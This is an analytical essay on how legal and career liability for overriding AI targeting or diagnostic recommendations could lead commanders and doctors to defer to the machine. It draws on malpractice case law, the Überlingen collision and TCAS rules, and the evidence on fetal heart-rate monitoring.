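# Liability for overriding AI recommendations as an incentive for commanders to defer

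## How accountability could turn from a reason to keep control into a reason to defer

Military officers answer personally for what happens under their command, and a court-martial, a board of inquiry or a superior writing a performance report can hold a decision against them. Armed forces now give officers software that recommends targets and courses of action. An officer who rejects a recommendation risks having to explain why if harm follows. Lawyers have debated this risk for doctors who reject a machine's diagnosis. The debate about commanders is newer, and it concerns whether fear of blame would lead them to make decisions themselves or to follow the machine against their own judgment.

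### One strike decision

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education and discussion, describes a situation in which the problem arises. At 02:47, an Australian officer receives a strike recommendation from a model supplied by a coalition partner. The target is one of seven on a list that the operations centre has worked on since the previous shift. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the officer has met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. The system's stated confidence is 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer on the radio has thirty seconds to advise.

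In the article, the officer authorises the strike and it goes cleanly. Suppose instead that she has doubts. The movements look more like a family's routine than a fighter's, though she could not prove it in the time she has. If she refuses and the machine was right, the man gets away and may kill soldiers the next day. If she approves and the machine was wrong, she has killed civilians. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, describes much the same pair of errors in the Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*. A commander may reject the output and suffer unexpected casualties, or accept it and find that the computer's estimate was mistaken. Hawkins does not compare the later consequences of the two errors for the commander, and the argument examined here depends on that comparison.

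### What the software does

An AI decision-support system gives a human assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It may propose targets, estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, or suggest a plan, as Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

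Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask a decision support system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead, and the system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

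In this example, a human authorises the strike, but the software has already chosen which targets and options that person sees. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover such systems. The staffs working with these systems are also shrinking, which leaves fewer people to give a second opinion. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that, with the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

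### The usual view: blame keeps officers in charge

American leaders have told officers and the public that humans will keep making decisions in war. Vice President JD Vance urged graduates of the US Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers in war, according to Air Force Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision-making to AI* (2026). In a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

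Accountability is supposed to make officers check what an AI proposes, because they know they will answer for a bad strike, whoever or whatever proposed it. "Just following orders" has been no defence since at least the Second World War, and a writer in the Australian magazine Inside Story says that, in principle, following an AI's instructions would not deflect responsibility either. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) applies similar reasoning to institutions, attributing any gap in accountability to their deliberate or negligent choices rather than to the technology. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.

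The argument that accountability gives officers a reason to keep control assumes that they have more to fear from accepting an AI's bad advice than from rejecting its good advice. That is a fair guess while most people distrust the AI, but a much weaker one if the AI has a better record than the officer.

### The reversal

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau made the opposite case about doctors in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They argue that once diagnostic software does demonstrably better than physicians, malpractice law will require its use, and a physician who overrides it will then be taking "a terrible malpractice risk".

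Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Negligence means causing harm by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, and lawyers call that expected level of care the standard of care. A bad result does not prove negligence, because a surgeon can lose a patient, or an officer a platoon, despite taking reasonable care. A court or investigator has to decide what a reasonable person would have done, and software that is usually right may change the answer.

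An override is a decision by the responsible human to act against the system's recommendation. Deferral means following the recommendation against one's own judgment, so an officer who agrees with the system has not deferred. Neither has an officer who trusts the system too completely to doubt it. Researchers call that over-reliance automation bias, and it can occur without any fear of punishment.

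The wrong-override penalty is the extra personal consequence for the decision-maker when harm follows an override, and the wrong-deferral penalty is the extra personal consequence when harm follows from accepting the recommendation. Either penalty might be a conviction, or something milder like a reprimand or a missed promotion.

Put in these terms, the reversal is a chain of six steps:

1. At some defined task, the system makes fewer mistakes than officers do on average.
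2. Investigators and courts come to think that a reasonable officer heeds it.
3. The system records each recommendation and each override.
4. Harm after an override costs the officer more than harm after deferral.
5. Officers know this, and defer even when they doubt the machine.
6. Human approval becomes nominal: an officer still signs, but her judgment no longer affects the result.

Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, comes close to making a military version of this argument. Today a commander who distrusts a surprising recommendation and follows her own judgment can defend herself by the accepted standards of her profession. But Simpson argues that once an armed force has authorised a system, the people who authorised it are responsible for its reliability, and a commander who uses it as instructed deserves neither blame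 nor praise for the consequences. That would bring the penalty for wrongly deferring close to zero.

Simpson then argues that a patient may turn down a machine's recommended treatment because she wants to understand the reasons, accepting worse odds for herself, but that a commander may not make that trade with other people's lives. He concludes that commanders have "a duty to comply" if the force knows that the system's plans achieve the objective with less risk to soldiers and civilians. This is a moral argument, not a reading of military law, so it leaves open what a tribunal would do to a commander who refused.

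Unequal penalties could lead an officer to defer even when she thinks the machine is probably wrong. Suppose she considers only her own exposure, and let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the machine is wrong. Overriding exposes her to the wrong-override penalty with probability 1 − *p*, and deferring exposes her to the wrong-deferral penalty with probability *p*. If the penalties are equal, she overrides whenever *p* is above one half. If the wrong-override penalty is three times as large, she overrides only when *p* is above three quarters. The officer at 02:47 could then believe there was a 70 per cent chance that the strike was a mistake and still approve it.

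Real officers care about more than their careers, and the law of war separately obliges them to do everything feasible to verify a target. Still, the calculation shows a weakness in the usual remedy of designating one accountable person for each strike. Doubling both penalties doesn't change the threshold, so the remedy raises the stakes for that person without changing which choice is safer for her. Heavier penalties might lead her to check further if she had an hour, but she can check very little in ninety seconds.

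It also matters whether the officer overrides the system by refusing a strike or by attacking. To blame an officer for refusing a recommended strike, an investigator would have to show that the strike would have succeeded and that later deaths followed from the target's escape. Simpson notes that nobody can know, even afterwards, how the plan not chosen would have turned out. When an officer attacks after the system has warned of civilians, the evidence is much clearer, because there are deaths and a log of the warning. A heavy penalty for wrongly overriding the system is easier to imagine in that case, and it would push officers towards restraint.

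Simpson also gives a reason to doubt that deferral would ever become safe for commanders. He imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defensive gun engages a thousand targets in five seconds. She could not judge any of them, yet her presence would let the military hold an individual liable and avoid responsibility as an institution. A military with that motive might keep punishing people who approved bad recommendations, however good the machine's record. The chain would then fail at the step that requires overriding to be punished more than deferring.

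Nominal approval, where it exists, would not prove that officers deferred because they feared punishment for an override. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that when a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as militants, Israeli operators checked only that the target was male. Wolf uses the report as an illustration but stresses that its factual basis is in dispute. If it is accurate, the volume of targets and the pressure for speed could explain the minimal checking without any such fear.

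### Having, consulting and following a system

People who discuss a duty to use AI often treat three separate duties as one. A duty to have the system falls mainly on an institution, such as a hospital or a defence ministry. A duty to consult it falls on the decision-maker, who must look at the output and take it into account. A duty to follow it would require the decision-maker to act on the output even when she disagrees.

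Most of what Froomkin and colleagues say about the standard of care concerns having and using the machine. They argue that hospitals relying on human physicians alone would face negligence claims, as would the physicians. Their warning about overrides is a separate claim, which one can reject while accepting the first. It applies only if the machine working alone still has a significantly better chance of success than the physician.

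The same holds for the officer at 02:47. If she had never opened the recommendation, an investigator could fault her for ignoring available information. But she opened it, weighed it and disagreed. Her disagreement is a fault only if she had a duty to follow the recommendation. A case in which a court punished someone for lacking a device, or for leaving it switched off, is therefore weak evidence that a court would punish her.

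Under time pressure, a duty to consult the AI can come close to a duty to follow it. If the rules require a commander to give reasons for departing from its advice, and her reason is an impression she cannot put into words in ninety seconds, the record will show the AI's confidence of 0.94 but no reason for overriding it.

### Why this is a forecast

The reversal is a prediction about how institutions and officers would behave, and there is little evidence on officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, describes existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

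The assumption that the machine is better is also uncertain. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, that data about combat are scarce, and that no system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. A strong record in recognising vehicles would therefore be little evidence that a system gives good advice on where to commit a brigade. Yet some military writers already distrust the human correction more than the machine. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-moment human overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat. An investigator who shared that view would be suspicious of an override from the start.

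Much also depends on what armed forces reward. A writer in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers exercise judgment as an obligation or learn to treat it as a hindrance. The law of war leaves room for either, since its test is whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision with the information available. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* says this standard gives commanders significant leeway.

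The article on The Cove finds no published Australian standard for judging a commander who acts on AI-derived advice. The defence department's AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles, but the doctrine that would turn them into an operational standard is still under review. Australia's allies have general phrases: "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the United States and "appropriate human oversight" in the United Kingdom. Neither settles how an inquiry should treat a commander who overrode the AI and was wrong. The article offers draft procedures for units to try in the meantime and ends by reminding officers that they can say no. It does not discuss what would happen to an officer who said no and was mistaken.

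## How a machine's better record changes what the law calls reasonable

The reversal can happen only if investigators and courts come to think that a reasonable officer heeds the system. Courts have spent nearly a century deciding when a careful person must adopt a new device, and lawyers have applied those decisions to AI mainly in medicine. The same reasoning may apply to commanders, but they have no malpractice insurers and no patients who can sue them, so it is not enforced against them through lawsuits as it is against doctors.

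### What people do and what they should do

A court can judge a defendant by custom, meaning what most people in the same trade do, or by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of custom. The two tests usually lead to the same result, but they can lead to different results when a device is new and few people have bought it.

In 1928 a tugboat called the T.J. Hooper sailed along the Atlantic coast without a working radio and missed the storm warnings. The trial court found that a radio would probably have prevented the resulting loss. On appeal in 1932, Judge Learned Hand accepted that coastal operators had no general custom of carrying radios, but held that going without one was still negligent. Suitable sets were inexpensive, and some operators already had them. Hand wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required".

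The Washington Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A 32-year-old woman went blind from glaucoma after her doctor did not test her for it. Eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40 because the risk at that age was only one in 25,000, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). Hand had been able to point to some tug operators who carried radios, but this doctor had followed the practice of his whole specialty. The judges still found him negligent because the test was cheap and could have protected her.

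In both cases the defendant had failed to obtain information. Neither court had to decide what happens to someone who receives a device's answer and disagrees with it.

### Putting a price on a precaution

Hand later gave judges a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), for deciding which precautions a reasonable person takes. Under it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a precaution reduces a risk without eliminating it, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

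The formula helps explain *Helling*. Suppose the test cost $5 and would have saved the sight of every patient with the disease. At a risk of one in 25,000, doctors would spend $125,000 on tests for each patient saved. A judge who valued a young woman's sight at more than that would call the failure to test negligent.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that consulting a diagnostic system costs a doctor $20 per patient and would cut the number of cancers she misses from two in every 1,000 patients to one. If each missed cancer causes a loss of $200,000, the expected saving is 0.001 × $200,000, or $200 per patient, which is ten times the cost. By Hand's formula, she is negligent if she never consults the system.

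But the $20 pays only for a second reading of the scan. Following that reading has a separate burden, which is the harm to those patients the system will be wrong about. The calculation therefore supports a duty to consult the system but leaves open whether she must follow it.

The formula comes from American law; English judges weigh the same considerations without the arithmetic, as Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026). She adds that the calculation needs figures someone can reasonably know. A doctor who cannot tell how often a system fails on patients like hers has no value for P.

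### Why doctors had a rule of their own

American courts were slow to apply this reasoning to doctors, and for most of the twentieth century they let medical custom set the standard of care. One reason is that jurors ordinarily cannot judge a treatment themselves, and asking what most doctors do is a workable substitute. Under New Jersey's standard jury instruction, for example, jurors must rely on expert witnesses to establish proper medical practice because they ordinarily cannot work it out from common knowledge.

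Judges also thought it unfair to expect a country doctor to match a city hospital. In 1880 a Massachusetts court required a small-town surgeon to have only the skill usual among surgeons in similar places. Doctors were also reluctant to testify against one another, and Froomkin and colleagues say that these rules together greatly limited malpractice claims. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, describes the arrangement as a unique privilege that let professionals set their own legal standard.

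English law reached a similar position in *Bolam* (1957), which protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a consensus that new research has overtaken.

A rule based on custom discourages new methods, because a doctor who harms a patient with a treatment that is better on average but not yet customary may have to pay damages. Partly because of this criticism, state courts began to abandon the rule in the 1970s. Peters counted a dozen states that had expressly rejected deference to custom by 2000, and nine more that had rephrased their test to ask what a reasonable physician would do.

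Courts could also move quickly once a technology had proved itself. In 1910 a Washington court declined to treat a missing X-ray as conclusive, after testimony that doctors took X-rays only out of extreme care. Eighteen years later, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a malpractice case.

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Courts often cite the institute's restatements but do not have to follow them. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, which include the state of medical knowledge and the resources available. Under this definition, a doctor can no longer defend a practice just by showing that most colleagues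 do the same. According to the abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries may sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. The drafters did not go as far as the *Helling* judges, and in a comment they described that decision as anomalous.

Section 6 of the restatement, which covers practice guidelines from authoritative bodies, may matter more for AI. A doctor who followed such a guideline can offer that as evidence of reasonable care, but a patient cannot use a doctor's departure from one to establish a violation. The drafters call this treatment "asymmetric".

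If courts treated an AI recommendation in the same way, following it would help a doctor's defence and overriding it would not count against her. The comparison is imperfect because experts write a guideline for a whole class of patients, while an AI system produces a recommendation for one patient. Still, the drafters saw the danger of turning advice into a rule and let doctors depart from the guidelines.

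### The argument that courts will require the machine

Froomkin and colleagues predict that courts will require doctors to use the machine, even without a new statute. They call a system "better" if it makes significantly fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumours, without making more of the other kind, such as false alarms. They set aside the harder case of a system that misses fewer tumours but raises more false alarms.

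Froomkin and colleagues argue that in states that ask what a reasonable physician would do, refusing to use a machine with a better record than doctors would be unreasonable unless the machine was very expensive. In states that still defer to custom, doctors could refuse it until most of their specialty used it, and then custom would count against them. A doctor can often defend a treatment that a respectable minority of the profession supports, but Froomkin and colleagues doubt that this defence would cover a minority who refused to modernise.

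They also expect AI to spread faster than most medical equipment. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million, plus $1 million to install, yet failing to use one is now malpractice in many cases. Diagnostic software needs no machine at the bedside, because a clinic can send a scan to a computer elsewhere and get the reading back.

The case for a duty to follow the system is weaker, partly because Froomkin and colleagues themselves make an exception. They say that if a doctor and a machine together do better than the machine alone, the combination should become the standard of care. The doctor's disagreements with the machine would then contribute to the quality of care.

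Recent evidence suggests that the exception matters. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone. The people and the AI made different kinds of mistakes and could correct each other. Written cases leave out much of what happens on a ward, so the result is only suggestive.

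According to footnotes in Froomkin and colleagues' article, a doctor who accepts a ludicrous diagnosis from a machine is negligent, and one who believes the machine's diagnosis is erroneous has a duty to step in. Yet the main text suggests that most doctors should rely on the machine even when they think their own diagnosis is better, so long as the machine's is plausible. A doctor who disagrees with the machine must therefore decide whether its diagnosis is plainly wrong or only less convincing than her own, and a court would review that decision after learning which diagnosis was right.

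### AI as a defence before it is a duty

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen regard tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, as inherently conservative. They predict that doctors who depart from standard care on an AI's advice will be able to use that advice as a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations" (quoted in HealthExec).

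Suppose doctors normally treat a condition with 10 milligrams of a drug, and the software recommends 20. If a doctor rejects the advice and the patient gets worse on 10, she has a good defence, because she did what competent colleagues do. If she follows the advice and the higher dose harms the patient, she has to justify departing from normal practice. Price and colleagues argue that courts will start to accept the software's recommendation as a justification long before they punish a doctor for giving 10.

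When the software recommends the standard treatment, a doctor who rejects it also departs from standard care, and HealthExec reports that she runs a greater risk of a lawsuit if the patient is harmed. She would run much of that risk even without the software. The same might be true of a commander. Doctrine would support her if she followed it instead of a surprising plan from the software, but if she overrode a plan that doctrine also supported, she would be going against both doctrine and the software's recommendation.

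The early stage that Price and colleagues describe could encourage deferral even if courts never became harsher towards overrides. Suppose a doctor considers only her own liability, and the penalty is 1 unit for a wrong override and 3 units for a wrong deferral. She then overrides whenever she thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the machine is wrong. If courts begin to accept the AI's advice as a partial defence, and the penalty for a wrong deferral falls to a third of a unit, she overrides only when she thinks that chance is above 75 per cent, even though the penalty for a wrong override has not changed.

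A defence for deferring pushes a doctor towards the machine only if she already risks some penalty for overriding it. If she gives the standard treatment and the law protects her completely, she faces almost no penalty in court for a wrong override, and the defence merely makes both choices legally safe. Pressures outside court, such as a complaint to her hospital or an awkward meeting with her head of department, could then decide her choice. Officers also have careers to consider, so a force that excused every deferral could push them towards the machine without convicting anyone for an override.

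Price and colleagues were forecasting in 2019, and they warned doctors that the law might change quickly. Lay jurors may also see these cases differently from lawyers, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments.

### Endorsement and explanation

Berz, who writes mainly about English law, argues that a system's better statistical record does not oblige a doctor to use or follow it. In her view, such a duty could arise only if the system is lawful to use on the patient, an authoritative institution has endorsed it for that purpose, and the doctor can understand its output well enough to question it. The institution she has in mind is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England.

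She says that before adopting a tool, doctors need to know its intended use, where its training data came from and where it performs badly. Then, for each patient, they need an explanation in clinical terms. As well as a figure such as "malignancy risk: 0.72", the display would show which features of the patient produced it, how uncertain it is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

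Nothing in the example of the officer at 02:47 suggests that she could ask why the system was so confident. Under Berz's test she would have had no duty to follow the recommendation.

The test is less protective once its conditions are met. A doctor who departs from an endorsed system is not automatically negligent, but she has to give a clinical reason. According to Berz, a doctor who declines to use an endorsed tool at all needs more than "mere unease", such as evidence of bias in the training data or a mismatch between that data and her own patients. An officer who thought that a target's movements resembled a family's routine would have more than unease, because she could point to something about this target. But she would have to give that reason at the time, and someone would have to record it.

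An armed force could also meet the endorsement condition too easily, because a defence ministry may certify a targeting system that it developed or bought itself. NICE does not build the products it assesses, so its endorsement is more independent.

Berz proposes how courts should decide these cases, based on *Bolam*, *Bolitho* and decisions on doctors who departed from clinical guidelines. Judges may ask for less explanation than she does, particularly if a system's record becomes very strong.

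### The average and the individual case

A doctor who overrides a system is not necessarily careless, even if everyone agrees that the system makes fewer errors than doctors. Suppose that a system reads 95 per cent of scans correctly, a doctor reads 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. If the only question is whether a scan shows a tumour, they will disagree on about 140 scans in every 1,000. The system will be right on 95 of those and the doctor on 45, so the system is right only about 68 per cent of the time when they disagree.

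If she overrode the system at every disagreement, she would do worse than it does. But suppose she overrides it only when she has unusually good grounds, 30 times in all, and is right in 20 of them. The system alone would have made 50 errors, and her overrides reduce the total to 40. Any of her ten wrong overrides could still lead to a lawsuit in which the patient's lawyer says she ignored a better machine. A court that relied on the system's average record would punish her for a practice that makes patients safer.

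The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system is consistently wrong. Froomkin and colleagues cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was generally more accurate than models built on known medical rules, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk and suited to treatment at home. Asthma patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who kept an asthmatic patient in hospital against the network's advice would have been right to override it, despite its better record.

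An accurate system can also produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Berz gives the example of breast cancer screening in women with no symptoms, about 1 per cent of whom have the disease. The test detects 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it will correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 89, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. Software that looked for a few fighters in a large civilian population would have the same problem.

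The alarm is probably false, but ignoring it could still be careless. Suppose a missed cancer causes a loss of $200,000 and a biopsy has a burden of $1,500, counting money and discomfort. The expected loss from ignoring the alarm is 9 per cent of $200,000, or $18,000. This is more than the burden of the biopsy, so skipping it would be careless by Hand's formula. If the only way to follow the machine were an operation with a burden equivalent to $50,000, refusing would be reasonable. Whether an override is careless therefore depends on the burden of following the machine as well as on who was more likely to be right.

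For a commander, the equivalent of a biopsy might be another drone pass. If she has no time for one, following a recommendation to strike means killing the target at once, and that heavy burden makes a refusal easier to defend. She can often heed a warning about civilians just by waiting. That is a second reason, besides the clearer evidence, to expect harsher judgment of an officer who attacks despite such a warning.

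Berz also notes that a system may outperform the average doctor without outperforming the doctor being sued. In the study of written cases, groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 per cent of doctors, so roughly 15 per cent did as well or better. It isn't clear how much this would help a defendant. English law measures doctors against an ordinary skilled colleague, and a doctor who claimed to be better than the machine would need records to prove it. Few officers would have such records, because few have made enough comparable decisions with known outcomes.

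By the time a patient sues over a wrong override, the outcome has usually shown that the machine was right, which helps the patient's case. The dispute is about whether the doctor was careless given what she knew at the time. Berz draws support on this question from English judges' reluctance to decide individual cases from population statistics. In litigation over oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury, for example, the court struggled with whether a doubled risk across a population could prove what had harmed a particular woman. Those cases concern the cause of an injury, so they are only an analogy for deciding whether someone was careless.

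### The law in 2026

Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. She discusses no court ruling on a doctor who rejected one, and reasons instead from rulings on older technology, clinical guidelines and missing records.

American law is also unsettled. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, finds little case law on the duty of care or causation where patients say AI contributed to an injury. Early cases have dealt with product liability, and courts have had to apply rules written for finished products to software that keeps changing after it is sold.

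According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no known reported opinion had examined the new restatement by March 2025, and states may adopt it at different times or only in part. The American Law Institute abstract advises doctors that many courts will, for now, continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice. In those courts, a doctor who overrides an AI to give the treatment most of her colleagues would give still has a good defence.

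## Three earlier technologies whose users were expected to heed the machine

Courts have said little about people who override an AI, but pilots and doctors have worked with automatic warnings for decades. Aviation authorities now require pilots to follow collision alerts. Obstetricians came to rely on heart-rate monitors that trials found to be of limited benefit, partly because they feared lawsuits. Doctors who prescribe by computer dismiss most of the warnings they see. The accuracy of the machines explains only part of the difference in how users respond.

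### Collision alerts in airliners

An airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS, or TCAS in the version that airliners carry) sends signals to the transponders of aircraft within about 14 nautical miles and calculates from their replies how soon another aircraft will come too close. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments from the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes two kinds of alert in its training material. A traffic advisory comes 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and warns the crew that they may have to act. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and is an instruction to climb or descend.

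If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who ignores the instruction gives up his own protection and limits what the other aircraft's unit can do. According to ICAO, this leaves the other aircraft less protected than if the first had carried no system.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone because his colleague had gone to rest. Technicians had put his radar into a reduced mode that lacked the visual conflict warning, and he did not know the warning was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

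*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the Tupolev and the Boeing collided. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as the pilot pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's system issued an instruction to climb and the Boeing's an instruction to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on that flight pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the alerts, repeated his order. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

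The Tupolev crew's choice to obey the controller looks less reckless given BFU's conclusion that the order would still have prevented the collision if the alerts had not sounded. The order failed because the Boeing's pilots were following their own alert, which was coordinated with the Tupolev's.

Written rules also supported the crew's decision to follow the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual listed lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". But under ICAO training guidance dating from 1997, pilots were to follow the alert if a controller contradicted it, and an annex made up mainly of technical specifications included a warning against manoeuvring opposite to the alert. The BFU listed these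 contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

The investigators objected to the freedom itself. They accepted in principle that a pilot should make the final decision, but wrote that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". FlightGlobal quotes them describing TCAS as a semi-automatic system that allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it.

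ICAO had begun to change its rules before the investigators finished. In January 2001, two wide-bodied airliners had nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew, and there too a controller's instruction had conflicted with an alert. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the Japanese investigation prompted a review, governments widely supported a stricter text, and ICAO's council approved it for use in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same duty in binding regulation for Britain.

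Pilots have one general exception: they may refuse an advisory if following it "would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane", in ICAO's words. Warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground also take precedence, and the system withholds all resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Pilots may not refuse because they think they can see the other aircraft and have a better way to avoid it. ICAO cautions that they may be looking at the wrong aircraft, especially at night. The exception therefore covers dangers that the alert does not take into account, but does not let pilots substitute their own judgment about the risk of collision.

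Compliance is also easy to check. ICAO expects a pilot to respond within five seconds, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to follow up these events. An airline can then find a crew that flew the wrong way even if nobody was hurt.

### Heart-rate monitoring in labour

Electronic fetal monitoring, also called cardiotocography, continuously records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Staff look for patterns that suggest the baby is short of oxygen, and may then deliver it by caesarean section. The older method is to listen at intervals with a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. Heeding the monitor means acting on a pattern that staff have judged worrying, because the monitor itself makes no recommendation.

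Engineers and doctors developed electronic fetal monitoring in the 1960s, and hospitals adopted it widely in the 1970s, according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a trial of software that reads the traces. Sartwelle (2012), in *Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, complains that hospitals adopted it without clinical trials. By the 1980s researchers had found that the trace was a poor guide to a baby's condition at birth, but American hospitals still used monitoring in about 85 per cent of births in 2002.

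The best summary of the trials comes from Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. They found 13 trials with more than 37,000 women, and 12 of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals:

| Outcome | Listening at intervals | Continuous monitoring |
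|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 36 per 1,000 | 59 per 1,000 |
| Seizures in newborns | About 3 per 1,000 | About half as many |
| Deaths during or soon after birth | About 3 per 1,000 | No clear difference |
| Cerebral palsy | About 3 per 1,000 | No clear difference |

On those figures, doctors performed roughly 15 extra caesareans for each baby spared a seizure. It is unknown whether preventing the seizure had any lasting benefit.

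The finding of "no clear difference" is compatible with a wide range of effects. The result for cerebral palsy rests on two trials and could mean anything from slightly fewer cases under monitoring to more than three times as many. Most of the trials date from before 1994, and Alfirevic and colleagues rated the evidence on deaths, cerebral palsy and caesareans as low in quality. Obstetricians who favour monitoring can also point to a pooled analysis, cited in *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, that found 58 per cent lower odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour, although the true reduction could have been as small as 2 per cent.

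The trace is worst at predicting cerebral palsy, the task that matters most in court. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a false positive rate of up to 99.8 per cent, even for patterns that doctors regard as ominous, which means that almost none of the babies with such a trace developed the condition. Staff often disagree about what a trace means, and the same person may read it differently on another day. A normal trace is more useful because it is a strong sign that the baby has enough oxygen, as *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* explains.

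### How far fear of lawsuits explains the monitors

Sartwelle, a lawyer who defends doctors, blames the courts. He argues that monitoring set off a wave of lawsuits based on the myth that it predicts cerebral palsy. Sartwelle and Johnston (2018), in *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, call monitoring the standard of care for most labours in developed countries and the cornerstone of cerebral palsy lawsuits. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse (2016), in *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section*, say that routine monitoring and the related lawsuits help keep caesarean rates high, at a third of births in the United States and a quarter in England. Sartwelle wrote or co-wrote all three articles and has spent his career on one side of these cases, so the articles are not three independent opinions.

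Better evidence comes from a synthesis, described by Alfirevic and colleagues, of 11 studies of what maternity professionals think about monitoring. Staff regarded the trace as proof of the baby's condition and as protection against criticism and lawsuits, but recognised that it also gave them a false sense of security. The synthesis shows that the motive exists, but not how many staff would switch the monitors off if nobody could sue.

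Figures on lawsuits are even less conclusive. *Electronic fetal monitoring*, an article for obstetricians, reports that monitoring was central to 43 per cent of obstetric malpractice suits and 66 per cent of those about a neurologically impaired child. But if hospitals monitor most births, most suits will involve a monitor recording, whatever their reason for monitoring.

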